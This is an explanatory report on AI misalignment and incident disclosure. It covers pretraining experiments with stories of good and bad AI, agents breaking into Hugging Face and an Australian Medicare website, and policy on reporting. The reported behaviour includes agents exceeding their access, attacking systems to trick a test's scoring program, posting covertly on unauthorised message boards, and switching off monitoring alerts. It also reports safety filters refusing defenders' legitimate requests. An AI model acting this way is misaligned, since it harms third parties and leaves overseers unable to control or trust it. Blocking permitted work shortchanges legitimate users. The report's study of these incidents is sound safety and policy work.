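|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Stories of good AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Ordinary text about AI does seem to make models worse, since removing it lowered the rate by 14 points on the main questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Adding more stories of bad AI raised the rate by only six points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones. A model that picked at random would score about 50%. Stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions.

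After further training, the model whose pretraining included the bad stories was *less* misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to plenty of bad behaviour may make it easier to train that behaviour out of a model. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the misalignment rate rose to between 67% and 74%. Further training then reduced it only to about 45%, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Developers should therefore be especially careful about the data they use near the end of pretraining.

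Good stories also work when added late in pretraining. Adding them in roughly the last 1% cut the rate from 45% to 1%, and the rate was 15% after further training. A developer could add them to a model it had already built.

Training on the good stories lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. Some individual losses were larger, such as a drop from 85% to 74% on a set of easy science questions for the model trained on good stories throughout. The model trained on bad stories throughout also lost three points on average, so the cause may be the extra documents and not their message.

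The models were small and only answered two-option questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still misbehave when it has real tools. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance could explain a difference as small as six points. They also didn't try the extensive reinforcement learning that frontier developers use. Most of the "stories" were direct descriptions of how an AI behaves in a particular situation. Ordinary fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well.

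Anthropic has seen related effects in its own models. In January 2025, its researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude tends to exploit flaws in scoring rules. The documents contained no demonstrations, but the model became more likely to exploit such flaws. Further training like that used for products removed the most serious behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's published experiments on deception. Transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the training data.

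The effect is therefore probably real, but public silence would be a poor remedy. The bad stories included throughout training totalled about 5.5 billion tokens, or 800,000 essays of 5,000 words each, and they moved the rate by six points. One more essay about AI risk will make no measurable difference to a model. Silence also could not remove what people have already written, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* onwards.

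Developers choose their models' training data, so they can solve the problem without asking anyone to be quiet. They can remove the most harmful documents, add good examples or do both. In the experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing all talk of AI, perhaps because the examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained without any examples of such choices has less guidance when it must make one.

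Researchers who publish detailed accounts of misbehaving models can include a *canary string*, a unique code that lets developers find the document and leave it out of training. People can still read the warning, but the method works only if developers search for the code.

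## What developers disclose about incidents and what they withhold

If a developer's models have already broken into somebody else's computers, its own staff may be the only people who know. Outsiders can't work out such facts for themselves, whereas anyone can argue about what AI might do one day. Silence about known problems is therefore harder to make up for than silence about opinions.

### Limits on what staff could say

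In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo turned down this agreement. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also ruled out criticism, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

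In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
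- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because a single employee could decide that the other channels had failed.

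Even if a company made all four commitments, an employee who resigned and spoke out could still lose money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested. Unvested shares normally lapse when an employee leaves, even if the company doesn't retaliate.

### Research that companies held back

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, and some staff said it was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the affected developers time to fix the flaws before publication.

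That December, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. When the economist Tom Cunningham left the company, he had told colleagues that their team was under pressure to act as its advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

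Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, so they are weak evidence of how much research the companies withheld. The reason for withholding it also matters, because a six-month delay in publishing a new training method mostly hurts rivals, while customers have a stake in knowing that the product they use is less safe than another.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack, was the first to tell the public about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI agent broke in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't yet know whose agent it was. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and fixed the weaknesses that let the agent in, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

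When its staff tried to study the attack with commercial AI models during the emergency, the models' safety filters blocked their legitimate requests because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to use an open model on their own machines instead.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs appeared in late May, weeks before the attack, when an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. So information that could have prevented the attack didn't reach the right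 people even inside the company.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff traced a security alert on 19 July to their own agents. They linked the agents to the attack the next day, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

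OpenAI went public about a day after it identified its agents as being behind the Hugging Face breach. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI didn't say what data the agents had accessed or for how long. Hugging Face published a technical account with lines of code on 29 July. OpenAI disclosed more at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

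Other organisations could use some of this information immediately. After 16 July, companies that process users' files could look for similar weaknesses and prepare an AI model of their own for emergencies. After 21 July, other developers knew that a supposedly isolated test could harm outsiders. The reasons for the agents' behaviour took longer to establish, and outsiders helped correct the first explanation.

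METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it, not to steal the answers, as many people had assumed. The agents could already produce the answers within hours. This matters to other developers because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

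### The Medicare break-in

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed billions of old test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates, based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website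 offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |
| Time from break-in to identification | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
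| Time from identification to telling the victim | About 1 day | At least 29 days |

The website stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. Australian officials were responsible for only the last five days, while OpenAI spent at least 29 checking facts it could have shared. Anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it during those 88 days. Other organisations also did not get an early warning that an agent asked to look something up might break into a website that refused it access.

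Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it contacted anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents.

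He also told the inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went into improving alignment, a rare figure for the resources it devotes to safety. By the earlier formula, a 10% share would delay a developer by about 24 days if its computing power grew fivefold a year, and a 15% share by about 37 days. Some of that work probably also improves OpenAI's products.

### What disclosure and delay cost OpenAI

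Hugging Face suffered the more serious break-in, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day OpenAI came forward that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Australia's leaders were much angrier about a smaller break-in at a Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way.

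OpenAI apologised publicly to Australians. A government taskforce began to examine whether the break-in was a crime, and the government gained another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. The contrast with Hugging Face's response suggests that OpenAI's delay hurt it more than the break-in did. However, the responses may also have differed because Hugging Face does business with OpenAI, and because a government has more reason to be severe when its own systems are broken into.

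Prompt disclosure didn't spare OpenAI questions from American officials. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced in August that 15 states were seeking answers about the Hugging Face attack. Senators from both parties sent their own questions in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley thought it was reckless to continue testing after the agents' behaviour came to light, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI had described the early signs of that behaviour in its own report two weeks before.

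In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly planned to question the companies' top executives. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, so the demands aren't simply a penalty for openness.

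California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. The rest were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

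*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants each defendant to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost far more.

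### Incidents that outsiders or rivals brought to light

Outside researchers revealed another incident before OpenAI did. On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the incident. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

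OpenAI said it had treated the attack as a security incident because it harmed another company, and had treated the wiki posts as a research finding. It added that the AI field had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Separating the two is a reasonable way to decide which team should investigate, but a poor reason not to tell the wiki's owners what had filled their site.

One company's disclosure can also encourage another's. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest test was in April. If Anthropic had noticed and reported the problem at once, OpenAI would have had at least two months' warning before its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

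### Why honest reporting can look worse

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how carefully it looks for them. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents, detects 90% of them and publishes all 36. Another has 100, detects 10% and publishes all 10. The second is more dangerous and knows less about its models, but it will look safer in a newspaper that compares the published totals.

A company's detailed reports also give its critics material. In October, OpenAI revealed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected, so it could probably have kept the matter private. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)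 reports that Bonta used the company's disclosure about suppressed alerts against it. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman complained that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab".

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who says nothing. This reasoning applies only when buyers know that the seller has something to reveal, and nobody outside OpenAI knew there was a Medicare incident to ask about.

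A company that considers only its own interests will compare two expected costs. Call the cost of reporting *R*, the cost of being caught hiding an incident *H*, and the chance of being caught *q*. Silence is cheaper when:

*q* × *H* < *R*

If reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million and a discovered cover-up would cost $100 million, staying silent costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email, so the chance of discovery was probably low. OpenAI sent the email anyway, which counts in its favour, but a rule for the whole industry shouldn't depend on every company doing the same.

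### Confidential reporting

Aviation reduces *R* by protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines.

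Two years later, the US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

AI has no equivalent with this kind of legal protection. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, but the agreement doesn't protect them from penalties. Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an unusual incident may be enough to identify one. Confidential reports are therefore better suited to near misses than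 to break-ins, where the victim has to know who was responsible.

### Whistleblower protection

A hidden incident is more likely to come out if employees can report it safely. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and barred them from retaliating against covered staff who go to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who finds a problem may have less protection.

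The danger they report must also be severe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare break-in was far below that threshold. Staff can also report violations of SB 53, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if nobody was harmed.

The EU extended its whistleblower rules to violations of the AI Act in August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers as well as illegal acts, but it had not become law when California's law took effect. None of these measures would compensate someone who resigns before his shares vest, as Coxon did.

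### Compulsory incident reports

A legal duty to report increases *H*, because a company that stays silent also breaks the law. Several deadlines already exist or soon will.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours |
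| OpenAI's voluntary framework | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 if a minor investigation is needed |

The EU code undermines OpenAI's claim that no clear standard existed when it kept quiet about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the code in full. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published a document explaining how its practices fitted the code and California's law. But the code's deadlines apply to serious incidents, and posts on a dormant wiki may not qualify.

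On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers more kinds of incident than the laws do, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready to disclose and can change the rules at any time.

The Medicare delay of at least 29 days would exceed every deadline in the table, but the break-in might not have triggered any of the legal deadlines. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which wouldn't have helped Services Australia close its website. A better rule would cover unauthorised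 access to anyone's computers and require the developer to tell the victim first.

Australia is considering whether to make reports of AI-related security incidents compulsory, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. Regulators can also limit the harm to companies that report honestly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish anonymised summaries instead. This protects companies and trade secrets, but the public has to trust officials to notice when one developer has far more incidents than the others.

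### Embedded outside evaluators

Evaluators working inside a company could find incidents that its managers have missed or would prefer to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let such evaluators in but reportedly still limit their access. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the terms of that access matter.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

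OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators also couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity. They could correct the public account of why the agents attacked, but couldn't judge whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent another attack.

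METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The researchers would ask what led a model to misbehave and how its training produced that tendency, according to The Decoder. Permanent evaluators could read such a log from the start and choose which events to examine. In late May, for example, an evaluator might have asked why agents were leaving each other messages.

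Giving evaluators access won't make the public more likely to learn of a hidden incident if the company can veto everything they publish. Evaluators also need a right to inform a regulator without the company's permission. No law yet gives American evaluators that right, and the auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord will work under contracts the companies negotiate themselves.

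### What there is good reason to withhold

Some details of an incident would help attackers more than anyone else. When software has an unfixed weakness, the AI developer should privately tell the software's maker and any victims, and publish the technical details later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one. If the maker does so in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses before its first announcement, so it could publish code less than two weeks later.

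A public report should never include working passwords or personal data. A developer can also keep its training methods from competitors indefinitely, as long as a regulator or evaluator can see what they need to investigate. Transcripts of misbehaviour may affect future models that train on them, but a canary string is a better precaution than secrecy.

These reasons don't justify hiding that an incident happened, when it began and ended, or which kind of safeguard failed. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report on the July attack omits the instructions its staff gave the agents. OpenAI didn't answer her question about them. Other developers could use those instructions to check whether their own tests encourage the same behaviour.

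Victims may also want an incident kept quiet. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to announce the Medicare break-in without mutual agreement. That was reasonable while his staff were still checking what the agent had done, and the government itself announced the incident nine days after the website went offline. But an agreement like this should have an end date, because otherwise an agency could use it to hide its own weak security.
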